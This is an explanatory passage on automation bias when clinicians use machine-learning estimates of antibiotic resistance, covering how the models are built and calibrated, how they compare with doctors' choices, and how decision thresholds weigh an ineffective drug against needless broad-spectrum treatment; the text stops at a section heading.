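# Automation bias when clinicians use machine-learning probabilities to choose antibiotics

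## Choosing an antibiotic before the culture result, and what automation bias is

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves and to neglect information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine, for example among doctors who read heart tracings alongside a computer's interpretation. Newer medical software uses a patient's records to estimate how likely an infection is to be resistant to a given antibiotic, meaning the drug will not inhibit the microbe at the concentrations it can reach in the body. Doctors see this estimate when they have little other evidence, before the laboratory has identified the microbe or tested any drug against it.

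### A decision that cannot wait for the laboratory

A 71-year-old woman, invented for this example, comes to an emergency department on a Saturday evening with a fever, pain in her side and burning when she urinates. The doctor suspects a urinary infection that has reached the kidney and sends urine and blood for culture. Laboratory technicians grow any bacteria in the samples, identify them, and expose them to a range of antibiotics to see which ones they are susceptible to (the opposite of resistant).

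Bacteria take time to grow. Theparee, Das and Thomson (2017), in *Total Laboratory Automation and Matrix-Assisted Laser Desorption Ionization–Time of Flight Mass Spectrometry*, timed more than 61,000 urine cultures at a four-hospital system in the United States. Even after the laboratory was automated, the median time from plating the urine was about 17 hours to identify the organism and about 41 hours to get a susceptibility result. Roughly a quarter of results took longer than 48 hours. These times don't include transport from the bedside to the laboratory.

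Blood cultures are no quicker. *Real-life evaluation of BioFire® BCID2 and Vitek® REVEAL™ for Gram-negative bloodstream infections* (Benyahia, Roger and colleagues, 2026), a French intensive care study of 50 patients, found that cultures typically turned positive 17 hours after the blood draw. Conventional susceptibility testing then took another 26 hours, while a new rapid device took 11. The device does not suit every infection. The researchers excluded 44 of their 94 patients, most often because its panel did not cover the species or because more than one microbe was growing. Other laboratories are slower. *Shortening the Time of the Identification and Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports that, after a blood culture turns positive, it usually takes about 24 hours to identify the bacterium and 24 more to determine its susceptibilities. A reasonable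 estimate of the time from first sample to full result is two to three days.

A feverish 71-year-old patient cannot go untreated until the culture result arrives. The doctor starts an antibiotic immediately, based on a guess about the microbe, and adjusts the choice if needed once the result is known. Clinicians call this empiric treatment.

### Two errors, and who bears them

Suppose a clinician is choosing between ceftriaxone and meropenem. Ceftriaxone is a standard-spectrum antibiotic that works against most of the bacteria that cause urinary infections. Meropenem is an extended-spectrum antibiotic that also works against many bacteria ceftriaxone does not stop.

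If the doctor gives ceftriaxone and the infection is resistant to it, the woman herself is harmed, within days. The largest figures on this come from bloodstream infections. *Association of Appropriate Empirical Antimicrobial Therapy With In-Hospital Mortality* (Ohnuma, Chihara and colleagues, 2023) covered 32,100 patients in 183 US hospitals. Among those with Gram-negative rods in the blood (the group that includes *Escherichia coli*, the most common cause of urinary infection), 12.8% died in hospital after an effective first drug and 20.7% after an ineffective one. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and severity, the odds of death with an effective drug were about half as high (odds ratio 0.52). The study is observational, so some of that gap may reflect differences between the patients that the adjustment missed. The first drug was ineffective in about 6% of the Gram-negative cases.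 In an earlier survey of 21,608 bloodstream infections, cited in *The Challenge of Bacteremia Treatment due to Non-Fermenting Gram-Negative Bacteria*, it was ineffective in 19% of cases overall.

Meropenem would almost remove that danger, but it can harm the patient in other ways. Ohnuma and colleagues list kidney injury, allergic reactions and *Clostridioides difficile* infection (a bowel infection that can follow antibiotic treatment) among the harms associated with broad drugs. Each course of a broad antibiotic also favours the bacteria that survive it, leaving fewer drugs that work for later patients infected with those bacteria. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* (Bosetti, Grant and Catho, 2025) reports that modelling linked 4.95 million deaths worldwide in 2019 to bacterial resistance, and that reviewers consider up to half of hospital antibiotic use inappropriate.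 Doctors see the harm to their own patients but almost never the harm to later ones, which gives an anxious prescriber a constant reason to choose the broader drug.

### What prescribers already consult

Guidelines name a first-choice drug for each type of infection and list the circumstances that call for a broader one. A hospital's antibiogram is a table, usually updated once a year, showing what percentage of each bacterial species cultured there was susceptible to each drug. If 88% of *E. coli* were susceptible to ceftriaxone, the doctor can start from a 12% risk of resistance. That figure is the same for a student who has never taken an antibiotic and for a nursing-home resident who has had three courses since spring.

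An infection specialist can tell those two patients apart, but one is not always available. AlGain, Marra and colleagues (2025), in *Can we rely on artificial intelligence to guide antimicrobial therapy?*, describe a national shortage in the United States, where trained infectious-disease physicians lead fewer than half of antibiotic stewardship programmes (a hospital's organised effort to use antibiotics only where needed and as narrowly as is safe). Stewardship teams also tend to review prescriptions after someone has written them and to work office hours, so they may not have been available when the woman with the fever arrived on a Saturday night.

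To help fill this gap, a statistical model can use her age, earlier cultures, recent antibiotics and hospital stays to estimate her own probability of resistance. In one study that AlGain and colleagues reviewed, decision support built on patient data and prior cultures allowed a narrower drug in 78% of Gram-negative bloodstream infections while reducing inadequate treatment, though the result depended on how much risk of resistance the researchers accepted. Most such tools remain experimental. Bosetti and colleagues note that developers have tested them largely on past records, and that the systems in everyday hospital use still run on rules written by experts.

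### Automation bias at the bedside

Suppose the hospital has such a tool, and it gives the 71-year-old woman a 4% probability of resistance to ceftriaxone and suggests that drug. She has a discharge letter in her handbag from another hospital, whose laboratory grew a ceftriaxone-resistant *E. coli* from her urine four months ago. The tool has no access to that hospital's records.

If the doctor has seen the letter but orders ceftriaxone because the screen shows 4%, that is a commission error, a mistake made by following wrong automated advice. If the tool instead displayed a message only for patients at high risk, nothing would appear for this woman. The doctor might take the blank screen as clearance, and nobody would ask about earlier infections. That would be an omission error, a mistake made by missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. The patient gets the same ineffective drug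 in both cases, but in the second there is no advice on the screen to question. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes automation bias as reportedly strongest when a machine classifies a case as normal.

The bias can also lead doctors to choose the broader drug. A high estimate might be based on a culture result filed under the wrong patient's name, and a doctor who accepts the estimate without checking the record would give meropenem to someone who does not need it.

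Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. A doctor who sees a sound 4% estimate, has no contrary information and still orders meropenem for peace of mind is under-relying on the tool. Verification means checking the advice against other information before acting, for instance by reading the letter, asking about recent antibiotics or calling the other hospital's laboratory.

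If the tool's estimates are accurate, 4 in every 100 patients with a 4% estimate will still turn out to have a resistant infection, and a doctor who gave those four ceftriaxone was not wrong to rely on the tool. But the estimate for the woman with the letter is wrong, because it leaves out an available fact that would have raised it sharply.

*Automation bias*, a review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), covers most of what researchers knew about these errors before the current generation of AI. They searched 13,821 papers and kept 74, mainly from healthcare and aviation. They reported that trust in the system, confidence in one's own judgement, experience, workload, task complexity and time pressure all affect how far people over-rely on it. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012), a longer account, pools four healthcare studies that compared people given wrong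 computer output with people given none. Wrong output raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). In the raw counts, 54% of decisions were wrong with the bad advice and 42% were wrong without it, so many of the people who agreed with the computer would have made the same mistake alone. Three of the four studies concerned heart tracings and the fourth concerned nurses checking infusion orders, so none measured the choice of an antibiotic.

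Goddard prefers to measure automation bias by how often clinicians switch from a right answer to a wrong one after advice. In four studies that recorded answers before and after, this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. Hospitals want such tools because they can improve prescribing overall, even if they lead some doctors away from a correct answer. In one of the four studies, 12% of cases went from wrong to right and 6% from right to wrong. In another, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, although 7% of cases went from right to wrong.

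The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including those for medical diagnosis, and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. Annotation is very different from hospital work, but the finding about effort should still apply in an emergency department, where verification nearly always means extra work.

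### When trust without checking is justified

Not all unchecked acceptance is bias. Doctors do not repeat the laboratory's potassium measurement by hand, and nobody thinks they should. Whether a check is worth making depends on four quantities: the share of cases in which the advice is wrong (*p*), the share of those errors that the check would catch (*d*), the harm from one error (*L*) and the cost of the check (*c*), with harm and cost measured on the same scale. Checking pays when

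*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

In a hypothetical example where the advice is wrong in 2% of cases and a check catches half of those errors, doctors must make 100 checks to prevent one error. At five minutes each, the checks take more than eight hours. For a young woman with a simple bladder infection, the error might mean a few more days of discomfort and a second prescription, so the time is probably better spent on other patients. For the woman of 71, the error could be fatal, and the check only requires reading a letter that is already in the room.

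So following good advice without checking it is not automation bias if checking would not have been worth the effort. Some switches from right to wrong are not automation bias either, because an unsure doctor who defers to a tool that is usually more accurate will sometimes replace a right choice with a wrong one. Similarly, Goddard notes that busy users' reliance on a system improves their performance when the system is reliable and produces new errors when it is not. Bengio and colleagues add that people often delegate to AI because it is convenient and practical, so forcing them to work without it could remove much of the benefit.

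The hard part is knowing *p*. A doctor may have heard that the tool is right 98% of the time, but its accuracy could be far lower for patients whose history is in another hospital's files. The formula also leaves out the possibility that people who stop checking may become worse at it over time. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it.

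### Why the bias is hard to see in antibiotic prescribing

In many cases, no laboratory result ever shows whether the first antibiotic was the right one. About 70% of the urine cultures that Theparee and colleagues examined after automation showed no pathogen. Some of those patients presumably had no infection, so the figure overstates the problem, but blood cultures can also be negative in sicker patients. In *Impact of Appropriate Empirical Antibiotic Treatment on the Clinical Response*, a study of sepsis in one intensive care unit, only 127 of 418 patients (30%) had a positive blood culture.

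The patient's outcome is a poor guide to whether the first antibiotic was the right choice. Ohnuma and colleagues found that about 79% of patients with Gram-negative bloodstream infections left hospital alive after an ineffective first drug, and nearly 13% died after an effective one. Doctors often change the drug once results come in, and a drug that fails in the laboratory may still have some effect in the body, as *Mortality risks associated with empirical antibiotic activity in Escherichia coli bacteraemia* points out. Across whole populations, the effect of empiric treatment on mortality is still disputed, and *Mortality After Delay of Adequate Empiric Antimicrobial Treatment of Bloodstream Infection* (Lambregts, Wijnakker and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier studies as inconsistent. Needless use of meropenem is even harder to notice, because the patient recovers, the prescription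 looks prudent, and any resistance it encouraged appears later in someone else.

Experts cannot always settle which antibiotic is right. Two specialists may agree that a patient has an 8% risk of resistance, yet one may give ceftriaxone and the other meropenem because they weigh the danger to this patient against future resistance differently. A culture result cannot show whether either choice was wrong, because that depends on how much risk is acceptable.

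For these reasons, many experiments use written cases with an answer fixed in advance, or ask for a decision both before and after the advice. Studies of hospital records can seldom do either. The chart entry is the same whether a doctor would have ordered ceftriaxone anyway or ordered it only because the screen showed 4%.

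## How a susceptibility model produces its probability

The 4% that the 71-year-old woman's doctor sees comes from a model trained on data from thousands of earlier patients. For each of them, developers pair what the hospital's records showed when a doctor had to choose a drug with the culture result that arrived days later. An algorithm then looks for patterns that link the two. For a new patient, the model uses only the records to estimate what the laboratory will report.

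### What the model takes from the record

Most of these models use similar data: earlier cultures and their resistance results, earlier antibiotics, hospital stays and procedures, other illnesses, age, sex and laboratory values. The number of variables varies widely. *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections* (Yuan, Luk and colleagues, 2025) used 152 for patients in Oxfordshire, England. *Personalized antibiograms for machine learning driven antibiotic selection* (Corbin, Sung and colleagues, 2022) used 43,220, because it gave every diagnosis code, drug order and test order in the record its own column.

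Past cultures are usually the most informative input. In the Oxfordshire models, the strongest predictor for six of the seven drugs was the time since the laboratory had last grown a bacterium resistant to that drug from the same patient. A recent resistant result raised the predicted probability of resistance most, and the effect faded over about a year. The inputs also included counts of recent blood tests and vital-sign measurements, which probably reflect how ill the patient seemed to staff.

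The model should use only information that was available to the doctor when choosing the drug, but it is easy to include later information by mistake. *ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) pooled records from four US academic medical centres. Some of these gave dates without times, so an antibiotic ordered on the day of a culture could have come before it, or after it because the doctor already suspected an infection. At first, 53.8% of the Stanford cultures appeared to have a same-day antibiotic entry. When the researchers removed all same-day entries, the median time since a patient's last antibiotic rose from 0 to 70 days.

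### What counts as resistant

A model's label is the culture result it learns to predict. Laboratories report some bacteria as "intermediate", between susceptible and resistant. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues count these as resistant because the usual dose may not work, while Yuan and colleagues count them as susceptible. The same laboratory report can therefore give two models opposite labels.

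Laboratories do not test every drug against every microbe, so developers use rules to fill in some of the missing results. For example, Corbin and colleagues, advised by Stanford's microbiology laboratory, assumed that *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* is always resistant to ceftriaxone. In the data of Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, such rules supplied between 7% and 21% of the labels, depending on the hospital.

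Some cultures grow more than one microbe. Corbin and colleagues counted a treatment as effective only if it covered all of them. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues scored each microbe separately, so a drug that stops one of two bacteria counts as one success and one failure, even though it leaves part of the patient's infection untreated. In 78,394 combinations of culture and drug, the drug stopped some of the microbes in the culture but not others.

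### From decision trees to a percentage

The 2025 and 2026 models described here use boosted decision trees, mostly built with the program XGBoost. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient had a resistant culture in the past 90 days and, if not, whether she has taken antibiotics this month. Each path through the questions ends in a number that raises or lowers the estimate. A single tree gives a crude estimate, so the algorithm builds hundreds in sequence, training each on the errors left by the earlier ones. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues allowed up to 500 trees, each asking at most six questions in a row, and scaled down each tree's contribution so that no single tree could dominate the estimate.

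The contributions add up on a scale called log odds:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ

Here *p* is the probability of resistance, *b* is a starting value and each *t* is the contribution of one tree. Suppose 12% of the training cultures were resistant to ceftriaxone and the algorithm starts from that average, so that *b* is ln(0.12/0.88), or about −1.99. The 71-year-old woman's record contains no resistant culture and no recent antibiotics, and the trees' contributions sum to −1.19. Adding this to *b* gives −3.18, which converts to a probability of 4%. If the other hospital's culture were in the record, the contributions might instead sum to 1.6, and the same formula would give about 40%.

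Developers usually train a separate model for each drug, so the doctor can see a percentage for each one. In *Personalized Antibiogram*, Goto, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2026) trained a single model for all drug groups, using data from 127 US veterans' hospitals. They hoped that training on common forms of resistance would help the model detect rare ones. For *E. coli* resistant to carbapenems (the group that includes meropenem), the joint model missed 21.7% of cases, compared with 28.8% for separate models. It showed no such gain for *Klebsiella*, another common gut bacterium. Both versions also require the identity of the infecting bacterium as an input, and the doctor does not know this when choosing the first dose.

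### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients with resistant infections above those without. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher number to a randomly chosen patient with a resistant infection than to a randomly chosen patient with a susceptible one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients given a 20% probability of resistance turn out to have a resistant infection.

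A model can have one without the other, as in this invented example, where three tools each estimate the probability of resistance for 300 patients.

| Group of 100 patients | Resistant infections | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded risk factor | 5 | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| Recent antibiotics | 20 | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| Earlier resistant culture | 50 | 50% | 80% | 25% |
| AUROC | | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

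Tools A and B rank the patients identically, but only A is calibrated. A doctor who trusted B would give meropenem to many people who did not need it. Tool C is calibrated, since 75 of the 300 infections are resistant, but it gives every patient the same number, so it provides no more information than a hospital-wide average.

Kuruvikkattil, Pulavarthy and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Pre-Culture ESBL Risk Stratification to Guide Empiric Antibiotic Selection*, built a model like tool B and then corrected it. They used cultures from 12 hospitals in one New England system to predict a pattern of resistance that often leads doctors to choose a carbapenem. Only about 14% of the cultures showed this pattern, so the researchers gave those cases extra weight when training the model. Its raw predictions then averaged 41%. The researchers had expected this inflation and planned a mathematical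 correction, called recalibration. It corrected the probabilities without changing the order of the patients, so the AUROC stayed at 0.763. The extra weight proved unnecessary, because a version without it ranked patients about as well and was calibrated from the start.

Kuruvikkattil and colleagues also show how a poorly designed test can overstate a model's performance. When they split the data by culture, so that one patient's cultures could appear in both training and testing, the AUROC was 0.809 for patients in the training data and 0.678 for new ones. The two groups differed in other ways too, but a model that has learned patterns specific to individual patients will look better than it is when tested on those same patients. The figure of 0.763 comes from a split that kept all of a patient's cultures in either the training set or the test set.

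A perfectly calibrated probability can still be badly wrong for an individual patient. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 patients a 4% risk of resistance and 40 of them turn out to have resistant infections, so the tool is calibrated for the group. Twenty of the patients previously had a resistant culture at another hospital, and 10 of those 20 have resistant infections now, a risk of 50%. The other 980 patients account for the remaining 30 infections, a rate of about 3%. Recalibration cannot fix this because the model's inputs don't distinguish the 20 from the rest.

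### How the models compare with doctors

Computer advice on antibiotics goes back to rule-based programs of the 1970s such as MYCIN, which doctors never widely adopted. Corbin and colleagues applied the idea to modern hospital records, training 12 models, one for each of eight single drugs and four combinations. The training data came from infections in adults admitted through two Californian emergency departments, and the models were tested on patients from 2019. The AUROCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.73.

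They then used the models to redistribute the drugs that doctors had given to 770 of the test patients, keeping the total of each drug the same. The redistributed drugs covered 85.9% of infections and the doctors' own choices covered 84.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Random redistribution covered 79.2%. When they repeated this with new models for simple urinary infections in Boston, the models did clearly better than the doctors, covering 90.4% of infections compared with 88.1%.

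Yuan and colleagues studied sicker patients. Between 2017 and 2023, four Oxfordshire teaching hospitals took 252,849 blood cultures. Fewer than 1 in 10 grew anything, and 2.8% grew Enterobacterales, a large group of gut bacteria that includes *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*. After exclusions, the dataset contained 4,709 infections in 4,243 patients, with a median age of 74. The researchers trained models for seven drugs on data from 2017 to 2021 and tested them on data from 2022.

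The AUROCs ranged from 0.680 for amoxicillin to 0.737 for ceftriaxone. At the cut-off the researchers chose, the ceftriaxone model caught 49% of the resistant infections. About 11% of all the infections were resistant to ceftriaxone, compared with 26% of those the model flagged and about 7% of those it didn't, so its warnings were useful but much less conclusive than a laboratory result.

Much of the missing accuracy comes from not knowing the bacterial species. When Yuan and colleagues added the species, which would be available to a doctor about a day later, the AUROC for amoxicillin rose from 0.680 to 0.827. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues found the same problem with ampicillin, a closely related drug. It worked against 99.6% of *Enterococcus faecalis* and almost no *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, so it is hard to predict whether ampicillin will work without knowing which of them is present.

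To compare the models with doctors, Yuan and colleagues took 919 infections from 2022 and 2023 that doctors had first treated with a beta-lactam, the family that includes penicillins, ceftriaxone and meropenem. They checked whether each drug was active against the bacterium and whether a narrower one would have been enough. The next table compares the doctors' choices with three simulations based on the models and with a simple rule that switches every patient on a narrower drug to ceftriaxone.

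| Who or what chose the drug | Inactive | Narrowest active drug | Active but broader than needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 30% | 26% | 44% |
| Models, using about the same amount of each drug | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Models, over-treating about as often as doctors | 21% | 34% | 45% |
| Ceftriaxone as the standard first choice | 11% | 24% | 65% |
| Models, matching that rule's share of active treatment | 11% | 31% | 59% |

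At the doctors' level of over-treatment, the models chose active treatment for at most 79% of patients, while the doctors did so for 70%. The simple ceftriaxone rule reached 89%, but it gave most patients a broader drug than they needed. The models could also reach 89%, with somewhat less over-treatment.

This was a simulation on old records, and in some ways it favoured the models. It included only patients whose blood later grew Enterobacterales, but the doctors did not yet know what would grow and may have been covering other possibilities. The researchers had no allergy data, so some of the models' choices may not have been safe. They also ignored gentamicin, which many patients received alongside a beta-lactam, because their earlier work suggested that it did not prevent the extra deaths when the main drug failed. In the wider group of 3,198 patients, 30% received an inactive beta-lactam,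 while 21% received no active antibiotic at all.

Yuan and colleagues also calculated how often doctors "detected" resistance, counting the cases in which they had prescribed a broader active beta-lactam. Doctors had done so in only 61 (19%) of 320 ceftriaxone-resistant infections. This probably understates how often they suspected resistance, because a prescription also depends on how much risk a doctor will accept. The hospitals' guideline recommended co-amoxiclav (amoxicillin with a second ingredient that blocks one form of resistance), and a doctor might have suspected resistance but judged the risk too small to depart from the guideline.

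### Which models have reached patients

Later models have used far more data but are only modestly more accurate. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built their 23 main models from 7.5 million results, and the median AUROC was 0.77 for urine cultures and 0.70 for blood cultures in inpatients. Yuan and colleagues suspect that there is a limit to how accurate these models can be. Missing data, such as antibiotics prescribed outside hospital, may be part of the reason. Chance may also play a part, because a patient can carry both resistant and susceptible bacteria, and no record can show which will cause the next infection.

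Researchers have tested few of these models in real care. Goto and colleagues held back their final year of data to imitate future use. AUROCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.85 across drug groups, but no doctor saw the predictions. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues let anyone try their models on a public website, which they describe as a research prototype unsuitable for clinical decisions. *Integrated evaluation of rapid diagnostic testing, genotypic-phenotypic resistance profiling* (2026) assessed a resistance model alongside patients' care in a setting with limited resources, but the model's output did not by itself direct any prescription.

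*Usability and Usefulness of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes the introduction of such software for urinary infections in Dutch general practice. Maguire, Clary and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of technology and disparities in antimicrobial stewardship*, summarise the INSPIRE trials, in which hospital prescribers were shown a message when a patient's estimated risk was low. A 2026 scoping review, *Artificial intelligence for infection surveillance, risk stratification, and antimicrobial decision support*, concludes that studies have not yet established that prescribing models benefit patients.

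### One patient, several correct probabilities

Two tools can give very different numbers for the same patient without either being wrong. A man with a fever might have a 50% chance of a bacterial infection and, if he has one, a 20% chance that it is resistant to ceftriaxone. Of 100 patients like him, 50 have no infection, 40 have an infection that ceftriaxone would treat and 10 have a resistant infection.

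If 50 of 100 similar patients have an infection, and ceftriaxone would work for 40 of those 50, three tools can show different probabilities for the same patient. A tool that estimates the chance of infection shows 50%. One that estimates the chance that ceftriaxone will work if the patient is infected shows 80% (40 of 50). One that estimates the chance that the patient has a resistant infection shows 10% (10 of 100).

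Published models address different questions. *Machine‐learning prediction of urine‐culture positivity in a multicentre test‐ordered cohort* (2026) estimates whether a urine sample will grow bacteria. This is close to the first question, although the paper's conclusion states that a positive culture is not a diagnosis of infection. The main models of Yuan and Corbin address the second. Corbin and colleagues also trained another set of models that included patients who turned out to have no infection, and counted every drug as adequate for them. Such a model would show 90% for the man with the fever, because it would count both the 50 patients without an infection and the 40 whom ceftriaxone would treat.

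The difference affects treatment because a doctor who sees "resistance risk 10%" might think that ceftriaxone has a 10% chance of failing against the man's infection, when the true figure is 20%. If later findings make it certain that he has an infection, the 10% should double to 20%, while the 80% stays the same. A doctor cannot know which kind of probability is shown if the screen gives only a drug name and a percentage.

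### Where the number fails without warning

Models learn only from patients with a usable culture result. Yuan and colleagues had to assume that risk factors work the same way in the 9 out of 10 patients whose blood cultures grew nothing. They point out that this assumption may be false for people who took antibiotics before coming to hospital. The drug may have killed susceptible bacteria before anyone drew blood, while resistant bacteria survived and grew. Positive cultures from such patients would then overstate how common resistance is.

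Corbin and colleagues tried to measure this problem. They identified patients who almost certainly had no infection, for instance because doctors stopped their antibiotics within a day and recorded no infection diagnosis. They added these patients to the data, then weighted it to represent those whose infection status remained unclear. Most AUROCs barely changed or rose slightly. This is reassuring about how well the models rank patients, but it depends on the records capturing whatever distinguishes the unclear cases, and it provides no information about people whose doctors never ordered a culture. A prescriber cannot detect this problem from the probability. At most, she might realise that her patient would not normally have had a culture.

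A positive culture can also come from colonisation, where bacteria live in the body without causing illness, or from contamination of the sample. Corbin and colleagues excluded one common skin contaminant and limited their study to patients ill enough to be admitted and given injected antibiotics. Kuruvikkattil and colleagues included all cultures that grew the relevant bacteria and had complete data. Of these, 89% were urine cultures and nearly half came from outpatients, so some probably came from people with no infection. A doctor can ask about symptoms and judge whether her own patient is infected, but she cannot tell how much cultures from uninfected patients have shifted the model's probability.

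Laboratory results can be misleading. Corbin and colleagues note that some bacteria look susceptible to drugs like ceftriaxone in the laboratory but can become resistant during treatment. *Machine learning for personalized antimicrobial susceptibility breakpoints* (2025) argues for setting the line between susceptible and resistant according to the disease as well as the drug and the microbe. A model trained on standard reports has the same problems, and the prescriber would notice them only if she recognised the particular bacterium, which usually happens after the first dose.

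Resistance also changes over time. Yuan and colleagues found little difference in performance between 2022 and 2023, but in the data of Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, testing on later patients instead of a random sample from the same years lowered the AUROC by about 0.04 on average. If resistance rises evenly across all patients, a model will still rank them correctly, so its AUROC will stay stable even though its probabilities are now too low. Between the training and test periods of Goto and colleagues, resistance to the group of drugs that includes ceftriaxone rose from 10.3% to 12.8% in *Klebsiella*, while the AUROC hardly moved (0.849 to 0.844). No doctor could notice a shift of two or three percentage points from her own patients, so the hospital has to compare predictions with culture results regularly.

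Moving a model to another hospital can damage both ranking and calibration. When Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues applied models trained only at Stanford to inpatient urine cultures elsewhere, the largest fall they displayed was for vancomycin at a North Carolina hospital, where the AUROC dropped from 0.838 to 0.738. They also tested a simple adjustment for hospitals with a different overall level of resistance:

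logit(*p*_local) = logit(*p*_model) − logit(*π*_train) + logit(*π*_local)

Logit means log odds, *p* is the patient's probability before and after adjustment, and *π* is the average resistance rate in the training data or at the new hospital. If the average rate was 12% in the training data and is 25% at the new hospital, a patient's probability rises from 4% to about 9%.

The adjustment improved calibration in four of the five tests where the local resistance rate differed from the training rate by at least three percentage points. The researchers used the true resistance rate in the test data, which a hospital would not know in advance. The formula also assumes that risk factors have the same effect everywhere and only the average rate differs, and it cannot correct a model that ranks patients' risk poorly. A prescriber cannot see any of this because the tool looks the same in both hospitals,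 but she could ask whether anyone had tested it on local patients.

The model fails in the woman's case because it lacks records held elsewhere. Corbin and colleagues entered a zero when something was absent from a patient's record, and Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues entered 99,999 days when they found no earlier event of a given kind. In both systems, a woman who has never had a resistant infection looks the same as one whose resistant infection is recorded only at another hospital.

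Kuruvikkattil and colleagues' model missed 359 resistant cultures at a cut-off that caught 90% of them. Only 1.1% of the missed cultures came from patients with a record of similar resistance, compared with 42% of those it caught. This is partly because the model gives low probabilities to patients with little recorded history. A low estimate is therefore weakest as evidence for the patients about whom the hospital knows least, and Kuruvikkattil and colleagues warn that travel and care elsewhere still matter for these patients.

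This failure is the easiest for a prescriber to notice, because the patient may know the missing information or have it in her papers. But the tool shows 4% whether or not there is a letter, so the prescriber has to think to ask.

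## How a threshold turns the probability into advice

To choose a drug for an infection with a 4% probability of resistance, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Decision-support tools usually store that decision as a threshold, the probability at which the advice changes. Below it a tool might suggest ceftriaxone, and above it meropenem. Developers or hospital committees set the threshold in advance, so a doctor who follows the advice accepts their judgment of how much risk is acceptable as well as the model's estimate.

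### Weighing two harms

Let *p* be the probability that the patient has an infection resistant to ceftriaxone, and assume that meropenem would work against it. If the doctor gives ceftriaxone, the expected harm is *p* times the harm of an ineffective drug. If she gives meropenem, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) times the harm of a broad course the patient did not need. Meropenem is the better choice when

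*p* × *H*_ineffective > (1 − *p*) × *H*_broad.

The threshold *p*\* is the probability at which the two sides are equal:

*p*\* = *H*_broad / (*H*_broad + *H*_ineffective).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. A 10% threshold implies that an ineffective drug does nine times as much harm as a needless broad course. Among 10 patients who each have a 10% risk, one has a resistant infection on average. Giving all 10 ceftriaxone leaves that one patient without an effective drug, while giving all 10 meropenem causes nine needless courses. At a 10% threshold, those two results count as equally bad. A 20% threshold implies a ratio of four to one, and a 5% threshold implies 19 to one.

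In the bloodstream infections that Ohnuma and colleagues studied, about 8 more patients in every 100 died after an ineffective first drug than after an effective one. If the choice of drug caused all of that difference, a hospital using a 10% threshold for such patients would be judging about 110 needless courses of meropenem to be as harmful as one death. Doctors would disagree about whether that threshold is too cautious or not cautious enough.

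In the formula, *p* is the probability that the patient has a resistant infection. For the man with a fever in the earlier example, this is 10%. The 20% figure is the probability of resistance if he is infected. With a threshold of 15%, a tool that used the 20% figure would recommend meropenem when the formula favours ceftriaxone. Poor calibration causes the same kind of error, because doubling every probability has the same effect as halving the threshold.

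### The same 4% in a stable patient and in septic shock

In this example, one needless course of meropenem counts as one unit of harm. If the 71-year-old woman is stable, with normal blood pressure, and staff can change her drug as soon as the culture result arrives, two days of an ineffective drug might count as 4 units. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, and her 4% risk is well below it.

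Now suppose she has septic shock, in which an infection causes dangerously low blood pressure and organs begin to fail. She may not survive two days of ineffective treatment, so that harm might count as 49 units. The threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 49), or 2%, so the same 4% probability now favours meropenem. These harm values are invented, but any plausible set would give a much lower threshold for the patient in shock.

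Checking the advice matters most when it could change the choice of drug. The letter in her handbag would raise her risk to about 40%. If she is stable, that takes her across the threshold, so reading the letter changes the drug. If she is in shock, she should get meropenem either way.

Surveys confirm that specialists accept less risk in sicker patients. For *Acceptable susceptibility thresholds reported in hospital antibiograms for Gram-negative rod infections* (2023), Hasegawa, Perencevich and colleagues asked infectious-disease clinicians at US veterans' hospitals whether they would use a hypothetical drug, given the percentage of local bacteria susceptible to it. The researchers varied this percentage at random and estimated the percentage at which half the clinicians would accept the drug. The last two columns here show those estimates converted with the threshold formula.

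| Patient | Lowest acceptable susceptibility (median) | Accepted risk of resistance | Implied harm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection, outpatient | 74.1% | 25.9% | 2.9 to 1 |
| Urinary infection, inpatient | 85.6% | 14.4% | 5.9 to 1 |
| Bloodstream infection, ordinary ward | 77.9% | 22.1% | 3.5 to 1 |
| Bloodstream infection, intensive care | 86.0% | 14.0% | 6.1 to 1 |

These results are preliminary. Only 104 of the 599 clinicians contacted gave usable answers, and the conversion assumes they were comparing the drug with a broader one that would work. In a Vietnamese survey, *Factors influencing choices of empirical antibiotic treatment for bacterial infections*, drug choice also varied with severity. When the source of the infection was unknown, 79% of participants chose more than one antibiotic for severe sepsis and 57.5% for mild sepsis.

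### What a hospital-wide threshold hides

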